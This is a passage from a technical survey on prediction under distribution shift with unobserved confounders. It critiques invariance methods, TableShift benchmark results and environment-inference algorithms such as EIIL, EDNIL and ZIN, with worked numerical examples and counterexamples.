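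$$\mathbb{E}^e[Y\mid X,A]=X+0.8A+0.2\,\mu_e,$$

and the gap between the environments falls from 2 to 0.4. Four independent proxies of the same quality would reduce it to about 0.12.

ERM improves as soon as the proxy A is added. It learns the rule X + 0.89A + 0.11, which has a mean squared error of 0.22 in training, compared with 2 for the rule X + 1 that it learns without A. In a new environment where the mean of U is 4, the errors are 0.32 with the proxy and 10 without it.

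The rule that uses the proxy A can fail if the relationship between A and U changes. If the variance of the noise in A rises tenfold to 2.5, the rule does no better than the one without A in environments like the training ones. The same happens if A keeps its precision but gains a constant offset of 1.5. In the dam example, the operators might start releasing water over the spillway, past the turbines, which would make power output a badly misleading proxy.

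Zuo and Wang work out when a prediction rule should include the proxy A in their model, where A = U − X₁ + noise. A shift in the mean of U makes the proxy more useful, because a rule without it doesn't account for the shift. Extra noise in the observed cause X₁ doesn't change how the rules with and without the proxy compare. Enough extra noise in the proxy itself makes including it harmful. For a rule fitted where all the variances are 1, this happens when the extra noise has a variance above 2.

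Environment-adaptive covariate selection turns this analysis into a procedure. It fits one predictor on the pooled training data for each candidate set of inputs. It then records how well each predictor does in each training environment, along with summaries of the inputs there, such as their variances and correlations. From these records it learns which set of inputs to use for which summaries. In a new environment, it needs only unlabelled inputs to compute the summaries and choose a predictor.

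This requires training environments in which the proxy sometimes broke down. It can also be impossible in principle, because different shifts can change the inputs in the same way. Extra noise in U and extra noise in the proxy's measurement both raise the variance of A by the same amount and leave its covariance with X₁ unchanged, but the model should rely on the proxy in the first case and drop it in the second. Zuo and Wang prove that no summary of the inputs can help when two shifts affect the inputs identically but favour different choices. Their procedure did better than fixed sets of inputs in simulations and two applications, though the gains were small in the application to census incomes.

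A 2023 method by Eastwood and colleagues is also meant to use unstable features safely. As Zuo and Wang describe it, the method first assigns provisional labels to the new data with a predictor built on stable features, then uses those labels to learn how the unstable features relate to the target in the new environment.

The coloured digits show why this can work even though the provisional labels are often wrong. The shape of a digit gives the right label 75% of the time. Let q be the unknown probability that the colour matches the label in the new environment. If shape and colour err independently, they agree with probability

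$$0.75\,q+0.25\,(1-q).$$

In the test environment, shape and colour agree on 30% of the pictures, which gives q = 0.1. Colour therefore matches the label only 10% of the time, so a model that predicts the label opposite to the colour is right 90% of the time, compared with at most 75% for a model that uses only shape.

The calculation requires the stable and unstable features to be independent given the label. Reddy and colleagues note this condition and add that ERM remained competitive with the method on a real medical dataset. A missing cause U threatens the approach more directly. If U affects both kinds of feature, they aren't independent given the label, and if no feature is stable, the provisional labels can't be produced.

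### A predictor for each environment

The last response is to combine several predictors instead of using a single rule. If U takes only a few values, one can train a separate predictor, or expert, for each value and weight its predictions by how likely that value is given the inputs.

Prashant and colleagues start from this weighted average in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*. Reddy and colleagues describe the result as a mixture of experts and list two of its assumptions: the observed proxies for U take discrete values, and every value of U in the new environment also occurred in training.

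In the flu example, on a day at 5 °C, one expert would predict 100 cases and the other, which applies when the new strain is circulating, would predict 300. It is hard to know how much weight to give each of them in a new region. Suppose a laboratory test detects the new strain on 90% of the days when it is circulating and gives a false alarm on 10% of the others. If the test is positive on 66% of cold days in the new region, the strain must be circulating on 70% of them, since 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Bayes' rule then gives a 95% chance that the strain is circulating on a cold day with a positive test, so the prediction for a 5 °C day is about 291 cases. If we had assumed that the strain circulates on 25% of cold days, the training average, the prediction would have been 250.

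The correction uses no case counts from the new region, but it assumes the test has the same error rates there. If a third strain arrives that causes 500 cases, no expert will have been trained on it.

Reddy and colleagues give a more general argument for environment-specific predictors, based on mutual information. The mutual information I(V; W) measures, in bits, how much knowing V reduces the uncertainty about W, and I(V; W | Z) is the same quantity when Z is already known. Let E be the environment that a randomly chosen example comes from, Φ the features and Ŷ the prediction. They use I(Y; Ŷ), the information that the prediction carries about the target, as the measure of success. Since Ŷ is computed from Φ,

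$$I(Y;\hat Y)=I(\Phi;Y)-I(\Phi;Y\mid\hat Y).$$

The subtracted term is the residual, the information in the features that the prediction fails to use. The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways to bring in the environment:

$$\begin{aligned}I(\Phi;Y)&=I(\Phi;Y\mid E)+I(\Phi;E)-I(\Phi;E\mid Y)\\&=I(\Phi;Y\mid E)+I(Y;E)-I(Y;E\mid\Phi).\end{aligned}$$

Averaging the two lines gives the general decomposition, which is exact. It contains I(Φ; Y | E), the information that the features carry about the target within environments, and four terms that describe how the features and the target differ between environments. One of these, I(Y; E | Φ), measures concept shift.

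Their Proposition 4.2 goes further. If a hidden confounder affects both X and Y, and either X causes Y or Y causes X, the four terms are supposed to cancel, leaving

$$I(Y;\hat Y)=I(\Phi;Y\mid E)-I(\Phi;Y\mid\hat Y).$$

On this account, a model predicts well by learning whatever relations hold within each environment, and enforcing invariance has no separate benefit. Reddy and colleagues use the result to explain why ordinary methods such as boosted decision trees often beat IRM.

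The proposition is false as stated. A counterexample has two equally common environments, with U = 0 in one and U = 1 in the other. X equals U, and Y is 1 when X and U are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Y therefore always equals X, so the prediction Ŷ = X is always right and carries one bit about the target. But neither X nor Y varies within an environment, so I(X; Y | E) is zero. The residual is also zero, so the formula gives 0 bits instead of 1.

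The error lies in the proof's two inequalities. When X causes Y, Reddy and colleagues argue that

$$I(\Phi;E\mid Y)\ge I(\Phi;E)\quad\text{and}\quad I(Y;E)\ge I(Y;E\mid\Phi).$$

Their reason for the first is that conditioning on a common effect of X and U opens a new path between the features and the environment. It does, but Y can also carry much of the information that the features had about the environment, and conditioning on Y then removes it. In the example, I(X; E) is 1 bit and I(X; E | Y) is zero. The two lines of the chain rule also imply that

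$$I(\Phi;E\mid Y)-I(\Phi;E)=I(Y;E\mid\Phi)-I(Y;E).$$

The first inequality implies that this difference is at least zero, and the second implies that it is at most zero. The difference is therefore zero, which proves the proposition.

It can also be positive. When the mean of U shifts between environments but the distribution of X does not, I(X; E) is zero but I(X; E | Y) is not. X then carries half a bit of information about Y within each environment and less in the pooled data, so the formula gives too high a value here.

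The abstract of the paper's later version still says that Reddy and colleagues prove the need for environment-specific relationships. In the *When Shifts Happen* slides for that version, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues present the same equation as a theorem, now with a continuous U. The counterexample still works. Let U be uniform between 0 and 1 in one environment and between 1 and 2 in the other, let X = U, and let Y be 1 if X and U are both at least 1.

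The experimental support for the formula is also weak. Reddy and colleagues estimate the information terms on real tabular datasets and find that I(Φ; Y | E) minus the residual rises with accuracy. But they estimate concept shift in the food stamps data at 2.12. The target in that dataset is binary, so no variable can carry more than one bit of information about it. The estimator must therefore be far off, and the correlation with accuracy relies on the same estimator.

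They also argue that adding a proxy for the confounder always reduces concept shift. It did in the example with Y = X + U, but it can also create concept shift. Suppose U consists of two bits that always agree in one environment and always differ in the other. The first bit is a fair coin flip. The target equals the second bit, the proxy records the first, and the other inputs are uninformative. Without the proxy, there is no concept shift, because the target is a fair coin flip in both environments. With the proxy, there is concept shift, because the target equals the proxy in one environment and is its opposite in the other.

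None of this refutes the practical advice. In the dam example, a model given the valley's name as an input can use a slope of 2 in one valley and 1 in the other, which reduces its error from 1.25 to 1. But I(Y; Ŷ) depends on the mixture of environments in which it is measured. For a valley that wasn't in the training data, the name doesn't help, and the model has to get information about U from somewhere else.

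Reddy and colleagues show one way to do this in their simulation of Simpson's paradox, where they add summaries of each environment's inputs, such as the mean and quantiles, as extra inputs. A simple version of the idea has X = m + noise and Y = X − 2m + noise, where m is −3 in one environment and 3 in the other. Within each environment the slope is 1, but least squares on the pooled data gives −0.8. If the model also receives the average of X in each environment, which equals m, it can learn the rule

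$$Y\approx X-2\,\overline{X}_e,$$

and this is also right in an environment with m = 10. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (2026), a follow-up by Reddy and colleagues, argues that boosting does something related without environment labels, by implicitly finding suitable environments in the data.

The summary helps only if the average of X shifts for the same reason as in training. If a recalibrated sensor added 5 to every reading, the model would subtract an extra 10 and predict 5 too low. When U shifts without affecting the inputs, as in the example where its mean goes from 0 to 2, the summary is the same in every environment. In that case, a few labelled examples can help more than any amount of unlabelled data. When the mean of U is 4, averaging Y − X over ten labelled examples and adding the result to X reduces the error from the ERM rule's 10 to 1.1.

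## Tests on tabular data

Census records, hospital files and surveys almost always omit some causes of the outcomes people use them to predict, so they are a fair test of these methods. Unlike the worked examples, they don't specify how the unobserved causes behave.

### All inputs or only the causes

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea that a model should predict a target only from its causes. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen are based on TableShift, a collection introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). Each task has its own split into training and test environments. In the income task, models train on eight regions of the United States and are tested on New England. In the diabetes task, they train on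 white respondents and are tested on all other respondents.

Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs by hand, using published research and the advice of a medical practitioner. They called an input causal if it almost certainly affects the target and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue. The arguably causal set also includes inputs that the target may affect in turn, and inputs whose effect is plausible but uncertain. An anti-causal input is one that the target almost certainly affects. The income task has 23 inputs:

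| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Age, gender, race, place of birth |
| Added in the arguably causal set | 11 | Education, occupation, hours worked, state |
| Anti-causal | 3 | Medicaid, looking for work |
| Other | 5 | Marital status, insurance through an employer |

For each set of inputs, they trained up to 23 kinds of model, with 50 tuning trials each, and chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.

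In all 16 tasks, the models that used every input had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training environments and the new ones. In seven tasks, accuracy also fell significantly less from the training environments to the new ones with all inputs than with only the causal ones. It fell less with the causal inputs only in predicting hospital deaths, where the model gave every patient the same prediction. Adding anti-causal inputs to the causal ones raised accuracy in the new environments in all five tasks that had any.

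Eight tasks had enough training environments for IRM, V-REx and similar methods. None of these methods beat an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal inputs.

The strict causal set gives a weak comparison, though. Only 5 of the 7,491 inputs for hospital deaths qualified, and in seven of the 16 tasks the models with causal inputs mostly predicted the more common answer. With the arguably causal set, which gives a fairer comparison, the fall in accuracy was indistinguishable from that with the full set in 15 tasks.

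Accuracy is also a coarse measure. If a household's chance of receiving food stamps is 10% in one state and 30% in another, the best yes-or-no prediction is "no" in both. A missing cause can therefore change the probabilities substantially without changing the best prediction. Nastl and Hardt suggest a related reason why ordinary training succeeds, which is that the best classifier in one environment is the best in all if the environments are only reweightings of one another. This holds when the weights depend only on the inputs, but not when a missing cause moves the probability past 50%.

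### Doubts about the sorting

Nastl and Hardt expected to have misclassified some inputs, so they repeated the tests after removing one input at a time from the causal set or adding one to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets of the inputs in each of 14 tasks. For income, 500 is a tiny share of the roughly 8 million possible subsets. But about half of all subsets leave out any given input, so a random search has a good chance of revealing a single input that does serious harm.

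In one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, the subsets of features that beat the full set all left out the skill that the question tests. That skill is clearly a cause of the outcome, and Nastl and Hardt had classified it as one. Its distribution differs greatly between the training schools and the test schools.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many of the supposedly causal inputs are unstable. They used Nastl and Hardt's published measurements for each input to examine three tasks with the largest gaps between the causal and full sets. In the income task, place of birth and race showed large concept shifts, while many non-causal inputs showed almost none. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either some inputs were wrongly classified as causal or non-causal, or there are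 unmeasured confounders.

There is a third possibility, because these measurements appear to relate the target to one input at a time. Suppose that income depends on education and place of birth in the same way everywhere, but that immigrants in New England are better educated than those in other regions. The relation between place of birth and income then differs by region, even though the inputs are sorted correctly and both causes are in the data. Their objection shows that the study can't determine whether true causes have stable effects, but it doesn't change the practical result that the models with all inputs predicted better.

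### Invariance penalties on TableShift

Reddy and colleagues used eight TableShift datasets and sorted the inputs in the same way. They compared XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, with an ordinary neural network, group DRO, IRM and V-REx. They averaged each method's results over five random choices of settings, without selecting the best. The table gives the average percentage accuracy in the new environments.

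| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Neural network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| IRM | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| V-REx | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

(The caption of their results says that the averages cover eight datasets, but the text mentions six.)

Nearly all of XGBoost's gain comes from adding the arguably causal inputs. The remaining inputs add 0.28 points for XGBoost, but slightly reduce the accuracy of the neural network, group DRO and V-REx. These results therefore support adding the arguably causal inputs to the strict causal set, but give little reason to add the rest.

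Averaging over random settings is hard on methods that need careful tuning. For V-REx, the possible penalty weights were 0.1, 10 and 100, and training lasted at most three passes through the data. An appendix reports a tuned comparison without XGBoost or V-REx. Reddy and colleagues tried 100 settings per method on each of five datasets and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. These are the accuracies in the new environments:

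| Dataset | Neural network | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 61.75 | 57.60 | 50.85 |
| Food stamps | 82.00 | 81.41 | 78.01 |
| Diabetes | 83.22 | 82.90 | 43.48 |
| Income | 81.46 | 80.16 | 60.20 |
| Unemployment | 96.04 | 96.10 | 94.84 |
| Average | 80.89 | 79.64 | 65.48 |

Tuning brings group DRO close to the ordinary network, but IRM stays 15 points behind. Part of that gap comes from the diabetes data, where IRM's accuracy varied widely between random starts. The training data for that task contain a single environment, white respondents, so IRM had no other environment to compare it with. Without the diabetes data, the gap is about 9 points.

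On the food stamps, income and unemployment tasks, IRM's accuracy was identical to two decimal places across five random starts, most likely because each model predicted the same label for everyone. A missing cause can produce this collapse, as in the dam example, but so can a penalty too strong for the amount of data. Tuning should have prevented it in either case, because IRMv1 with a very weak penalty is nearly the same as ordinary training. A search that included such penalties and selected for accuracy should have found a model about as good as the ordinary network. The search range or the training procedure therefore probably explains much of the gap between IRM and the ordinary network.

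Nastl and Hardt searched penalty weights from 0.1 to 100,000. In their tests, IRM and V-REx typically performed within the range of ordinary models trained on the two causal sets. These results are better evidence about the methods, which gave no advantage but didn't usually fail this badly.

### Measuring concept shift

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of ordinary training to hidden confounding, and offer measurements of the shifts in each dataset as evidence. They estimate concept shift, I(Y; E | X), at about 2 bits for seven of the eight datasets, including food stamps. These estimates are impossible because a binary target allows at most 1 bit.

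Their other measurements allow a check. By the chain rule for mutual information,

$$I(Y;E\mid X)=I(Y;E)+I(X;E\mid Y)-I(X;E),$$

and they estimate all three terms on the right. The two sides should agree, but they are far apart:

| Dataset | Reported concept shift | Implied by the other three terms |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 2.03 | 0.08 |
| Food stamps | 2.12 | 0.05 |
| Income | 2.06 | 0.10 |
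| Public health coverage | 1.95 | 0.42 |
| Unemployment | 2.01 | 0.02 |
| Diabetes | 2.13 | 0.06 |
| Hypertension | 1.88 | 0.24 |
| Correct answers by students | 0.37 | 0.25 |

A probable cause is the software toolbox, which estimates information from the distances between neighbouring data points, a method suited to continuous quantities. Here the target and the environment are categories, so many points have identical values and the distances mean little.

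The values in the second column are at least possible, but they come from the same software and from small differences between uncertain numbers, so they can't be used to rank the datasets. Reddy and colleagues also report that all their measurements differ significantly from zero. This shows only that the estimates barely change from one random sample to the next, which would also be true of an estimator that is always wrong by the same amount.

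Nastl and Hardt's measurements of concept shift are also hard to use. They range from 0.01 for lead in children's blood to 47 billion for length of stay in intensive care. By their measure, the shift in the food stamps data is over 450 times the shift in the income data, whereas in the second column above it is about half as large.

Prediction errors are a more direct guide. If a model does much worse in a new place than the best model trained there, the relation between inputs and target has probably changed, which is called concept shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested 86,000 model configurations on five tabular datasets and found that concept shift was the most common kind of shift. It was the main reason for the drop in performance in 80% of the 169 pairs of training and test environments where performance fell significantly.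 Because they chose only pairs with such drops, the 80% figure describes what usually goes wrong when a model fails, and is weaker evidence of how often models fail.

Reddy and colleagues cite the same study for the remedy of collecting more inputs to make the relation more stable across environments. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* tests this idea on 7,650 pairs of places. It uses a language model to turn each record into numerical features. The record can include a description of the place to help make up for missing variables.

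### Why ordinary training does well

Poor tuning can explain the worst results for IRM and V-REx, but not why carefully tuned versions failed to beat ordinary models. The environments may have differed too little for invariance to help. The tuned neural network scored only 1.2 to 4.4 points lower in the new environments than in the training ones. Even for food stamps, the drop was 2.7 points, perhaps because most households would get the same answer under any state's rules.

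A simulation by Machlanski and colleagues shows how large a change has to be. With a single non-causal input X₂, it amounts to

$$Y=aX_1+sX_2+\text{noise},$$

where s is 1 in training and may differ in the test. (The equation describes a correlation and does not make X₂ a cause.) If X₁ and X₂ are independent and X₂ and the noise have variance 1, a model with both inputs has error 1 + (1 − s)², and a model with only X₁ has error 1 + s². Dropping X₂ therefore helps only if its link to the target loses more than half its strength. When the link reverses completely, to s = −1, the errors are 5 and 2.

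*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes the same case about popular benchmarks generally, arguing that ordinary training often wins on them because their test data lack the harmful changes in spurious correlations that the benchmarks are supposed to test for.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, reach a similar conclusion for linear regression with a few labelled examples from the new environment. They study when these examples can identify the best of several predictors, each built on a set of inputs that might be invariant. With n labelled examples and k candidate predictors, the differences in error must be at least of the order of log(k)/n. No algorithm can reliably exploit smaller differences, even with unlimited training data from other environments.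 Large shifts produce large differences, so causal knowledge helps most when the shift is large.

The case for hidden confounding is plausible but indirect. Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal inputs one at a time, and in some tasks accuracy in new environments fell when they removed the survey year or the state. They suggest that these inputs carry information about economic conditions, which would make them proxies for a missing cause. But an informative input can improve predictions even when no confounder is hidden. Reddy and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list possible hidden confounders, and for the food stamps task it proposed local economic conditions and state assistance policies. These hypotheses are reasonable, but neither team tested for hidden confounding directly on real data by adding the missing variable and checking whether the concept shift disappears.

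The choice of environments may also have hidden the effect of a missing cause. States set the eligibility rules for food stamps, but each environment in that task is a region of several states. A penalty that compares regions uses only averages over different sets of rules, so it may miss the variation between states. Including the state as an input doesn't solve this for the test region, because its states never appear in the training data.

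## Inferring environments when nobody has labelled them

Unlike the census data, many datasets aren't divided into environments. For example, photographs from the web and records merged from several hospitals often have no record of their origin. Environment inference uses an algorithm to divide the data into environments. This can work well, but only with help from outside the data, because pooled examples of inputs and targets don't show which relations are stable.

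### One dataset, two explanations

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show this with two features, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y, each of which is 0 or 1. The pooled data contain four kinds of example:

| Kind of example | Share |
|---|---|
| Both features match Y | 0.6375 |
| Only X₁ matches Y | 0.1125 |
| Only X₂ matches Y | 0.2125 |
| Neither matches Y | 0.0375 |

Two processes, each with two equally large environments, produce exactly these shares. In one, X₁ determines Y, except that Y is flipped at random in 25% of cases, and X₂ is an effect of Y that is more reliable in one environment than in the other. In the other process, X₂ determines Y, with random flips in 15% of cases, and X₁ is the effect whose reliability changes. The table shows how often each feature matches Y.

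| Process | Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ is the cause | X₁ | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| | X₂ | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| X₂ is the cause | X₁ | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| | X₂ | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Environment labels make the stable feature obvious. Without them, only the last column is available, and it is the same for both processes. A model that relies on X₁ will stay 75% accurate in new environments if X₁ is the cause, but could fail badly if X₂ is.

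Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues generalises the example. For any process that generates the joint distribution P(X, Y), some other process generates the same distribution but has different invariant features, including some that were spurious in the original. When there is one invariant feature X_I, the proof reverses its role with that of the spurious features X_s. The new process draws X_s first, then Y given X_s, and then X_I given both. By the chain rule of probability,

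$$P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_I\mid Y,X_s)=P(X_I,X_s,Y),$$

so the data look the same, although the target now depends on X_s and noise. More data can't help, since the two distributions are identical. The theorem doesn't imply that environment inference always fails. It implies that when a method succeeds, it does so thanks to an assumption that the pooled data can't confirm.

Lin and colleagues tested this on two collections of coloured digits. The label depends on the digit's shape in one collection and on its colour in the other, and the remaining feature is spurious. In the test data, the spurious feature matches the label for only 10% of the pictures. EIIL, one of the best-known inference methods, had these test accuracies:

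| Method | Shape is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with true environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

The pooled training data have the same mix of shapes, colours and class labels in both collections, so ERM relies mainly on colour in both and EIIL mainly on shape. IRM does well on both because it has the environment labels.

### Splitting by the errors of a first model

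Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced EIIL, which has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, usually by ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed and divide the examples into two environments so that the IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or group DRO.

In classification, the second step of EIIL tends to put the examples that the reference model gets right into one environment and those it gets wrong into the other. Multiplying the model's output by a number slightly above 1 makes all its predictions more confident, which lowers the loss on examples it got right and raises the loss on those it got wrong. The IRMv1 penalty is large when these changes don't cancel within an environment, as happens when the two groups are separated.

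In the two-feature example, suppose the reference model uses only X₂. After the split, X₂ always matches the target in one environment and never does in the other. X₁ matches it 75% of the time in both, since 0.6375/0.85 and 0.1125/0.15 are both 0.75. IRM therefore keeps X₁, which is correct if X₁ is the cause and wrong if X₂ is. If the reference model used only X₁, IRM would keep X₂ instead, because X₂ would match the target 85% of the time in both environments.

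The assumption that the reference model relies on spurious features thus replaces the labels. Creager and colleagues prove that a model that relies only on spurious features gives the greatest possible violation of invariance. When the assumption holds, the inferred environments can be better than the original ones because they differ more. Colour matches the label in 80% of the pictures in one original environment and 90% in the other, compared with 0% and 100% in the ideal inferred environments.

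Creager (2023, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*) varied the share of flipped labels in the coloured digits to see when EIIL works. With more than 20% of labels flipped, colour predicts the label better than shape, and EIIL matched or beat IRM given the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, where shape is the better predictor, EIIL failed and ERM did well.

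Someone who doesn't know which feature is spurious can't easily tell which of these cases applies. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, found a related problem with the pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. A reference model that trains for longer starts to use the bird as well as the background, so its errors become less informative about the background. When the reference model was trained for 500 steps instead of 100, EIIL's score on held-out training data rose from 94.7% to 95.8%, but its test results were much worse. Choosing the setting with the best held-out score, as is usual, would therefore have picked the wrong one.

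Creager and colleagues also consider a more direct measure of violation, which compares the average label in the two environments among examples with the same prediction. Putting each of the two classes in its own environment maximises this measure, but the split is useless because the target then never varies within an environment and every feature looks unstable.

### Clusters and competing predictors

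In *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, Liu and colleagues infer the environments and learn the invariant relation jointly. Their method, HRM, treats the data as a mixture of clusters, each with its own function from the spurious features to the target. It alternates between assigning examples to clusters and fitting these functions. An invariant predictor trained on the clusters then helps improve the next round of clustering.

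HRM needs no biased reference model, but according to Lin and colleagues it assumes that spurious relations differ more between clusters than invariant ones do. In their tests, its worst-case squared error on house prices was 0.57, compared with 0.67 for ERM. In a simulated two-class classification task, its accuracy was about 50% in every setting, no better than guessing. HRM also works directly on the raw inputs, which makes it unsuitable for images. A later kernel-based version removes this restriction but is computationally demanding and unstable. Huang and colleagues ran it on 5,000 of their 50,000 coloured digits, and its accuracy on the reversed test data averaged 58.0%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points across ten runs.

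Huang and colleagues propose EDNIL, which replaces the clusters with a single neural network. The network has a shared representation Ψ and several output layers, or heads, one for each environment. The probability that an example (x, y) belongs to environment e depends on how well that environment's head f_e predicts it:

$$P(e\mid x,y)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\ell(f_e(\Psi(x)),y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{e'}\exp\!\big(-\ell(f_{e'}(\Psi(x)),y)/\tau\big)},$$

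where τ controls how sharply the method distinguishes between heads. Each example goes to the head with the smallest error, and training then makes that head better at examples of this kind and the others worse. A separate model learns from the resulting environments with IRM.

By itself, this competition tends to produce one head per class, the useless split described above. EDNIL therefore has a second loss term that keeps the environments independent of the target. A third term discourages splits where the current invariant model's error differs between environments, so that the heads don't compete over stable relations.

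Huang and colleagues tested these terms on census records, resampled so that 90% of men and 10% of women had high incomes in training and the reverse in the test. These are the accuracies on the reversed data:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 40.7% |
| EIIL | 70.2% |
| EDNIL | 77.5% |
| EDNIL without the invariance term | 72.5% |
| EDNIL without the independence term | 41.3% |
| IRM with ideal environments | 78.8% |

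The independence term accounts for nearly all of the gain over ERM, but it also makes EDNIL unsuitable for many problems with an unobserved cause. For example, if a new flu strain raises the number of cases, the target differs between periods with and without the strain, so the term penalises separating these periods into different environments.

On less artificial data, the gains were smaller. For waterbirds on land, accuracy was 72.8% for ERM, 68.6% for EIIL and 78.6% for EDNIL. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 54.5% on the examples with misleading cues. IRM with ideal environments reached only 56.9% there, so better inferred environments could not have added much.

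### Splitting by time, place or other side information

Lin and colleagues respond to their own impossibility theorem by asking for one more piece of data per example, an auxiliary variable A such as the date or the location. Their method, ZIN, learns a function ρ that divides the examples among K environments using A alone. It solves

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\{w_k\}}\ R(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(w\circ\Phi)-R_{\rho^{(k)}}(w_k\circ\Phi)\Big],$$

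where R is the average error on all the data and R_{ρ^(k)} is the contribution of the k-th inferred environment to it. The bracket measures how much an environment would gain by replacing the shared predictor w with its own predictor w_k. The maximisation looks for the division with the largest total gain, and the minimisation looks for a representation that performs well even under that division.

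Suppose X₁ is the cause in the two-feature example, the two environments are the first and second halves of a year, and A is the date. The table gives the loss and the penalty, in bits, for each choice of features.

| Features used | Loss | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.811 | 0 |
| X₂ | 0.610 | 0.0144 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.511 | 0.0123 |

Using X₁ alone gives the lowest total once λ exceeds about 24. The penalties are small because a feature that is right 80% of the time in one half-year and 90% in the other is fairly stable.

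ZIN finds the invariant features under two conditions. Write H(Y | V) for the uncertainty about Y that remains when V is known. The date, or whatever else serves as A, must tell us nothing more about the target once we know the invariant features:

$$H(Y\mid X_I,\rho(A))=H(Y\mid X_I)\quad\text{for every }\rho.$$

And for each spurious feature X_s^k, some division must expose its instability:

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(A))\ge C>0\quad\text{for some }\rho.$$

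For selecting among given features, Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient when λ is in a suitable range and some further assumptions hold, for example that each feature adds information about the target. They also prove that both are necessary. ZIN discards some invariant features if the equality fails and keeps a spurious one if the inequality fails. They prove a similar positive result for linear representations but have none for general neural networks.

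A simulation shows how much the choice of A matters. Each example has a position on a map, and the spurious relation changes from south to north but not from west to east. The table gives the accuracy in the worst test environment.

| Variable used for the split | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|
| North–south position | 77.2% |
| West–east position | 16.8% |
| Both | 77.3% |
| The inputs X | 26.0% |
| The inputs and the target | 58.9% |
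| None (ERM) | 16.6% |

Using the target to make the split violates the condition on the invariant features, because the environment then reveals the target. Lin and colleagues show that the same is true of any method that can assign each example to any environment, including EIIL. Such a split can still improve on ERM, as it does here.

In real data, the conditions are hard to check. One task was to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph is smiling, which is spuriously related to the person's sex. ZIN was not given the sex label but could use other annotations, such as age and glasses. Its worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as for ERM, and 67.3% with seven. Smiling may partly cause one of the seven, high cheekbones, which would violate the first condition. A mild violation may therefore do little damage. Another task was to identify land cover in Africa from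 training data on other continents. Splitting by location gave 66.1% and splitting by climate gave 62.5%, compared with 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues say climate did worse than location because it directly helps predict land cover.

Wang and colleagues also combine ZIN with their total-variation method, which trains λ along with the model so that users do not have to tune it. The information about environments still has to come from A.

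The first condition is hard to meet when a cause is unobserved. Time and place are the most natural choices for A, but an unobserved cause is also most likely to depend on them. In the dam example, the valley's name indicates whether the operators release water when it rains, so it helps predict the river's level even when the rainfall is known. ZIN would find the split between the valleys and penalise rainfall because its slope differs between them, as IRM does when given the labels. Because ZIN searches for the worst division, it can also find such differences within environments that someone had labelled as uniform.

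### Finding the dividing variable among the inputs

*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIVA, a method designed to avoid the need for a carefully chosen auxiliary variable. TIVA uses the same min-max objective as ZIN but divides the data using the inputs that are statistically independent of the target.

Suppose river gauges drift as they age. A gauge's age is unrelated to the river's level, but it changes how the gauge's readings relate to that level. Dividing the records by gauge age therefore shows that the reading is an unstable predictor of the level, without making rainfall look unstable.

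The theory relies on two assumptions from causal inference. One, the Markov property, implies that once a variable's direct causes are known, it is independent of everything except its own effects, direct or indirect. The other, faithfulness, rules out causal influences that cancel exactly. Faithfulness implies that an input independent of Y can't be an effect of Y. The Markov property then implies that the input is also independent of Y given the invariant features, which is ZIN's first condition. ZIN's second condition still requires these inputs to reveal the instability of every spurious feature.

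This criterion also gives some protection when a cause is unobserved. An input that carries information about U is normally also related to the target, so TIVA would not use it to divide the data. But the independence test has to detect more than differences in averages. In the dam example, the average level is the same in both valleys, and only the spread of levels shows that the valley's name is related to the target.

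Tan and colleagues' algorithms depart from the theory in important ways. For tabular data, TIVA trains a predictor with a penalty on the number of inputs and treats the inputs it leaves out as independent of the target. But a good predictor would use the gauge's age to correct the reading, so this procedure may exclude the variable needed to infer the environments.

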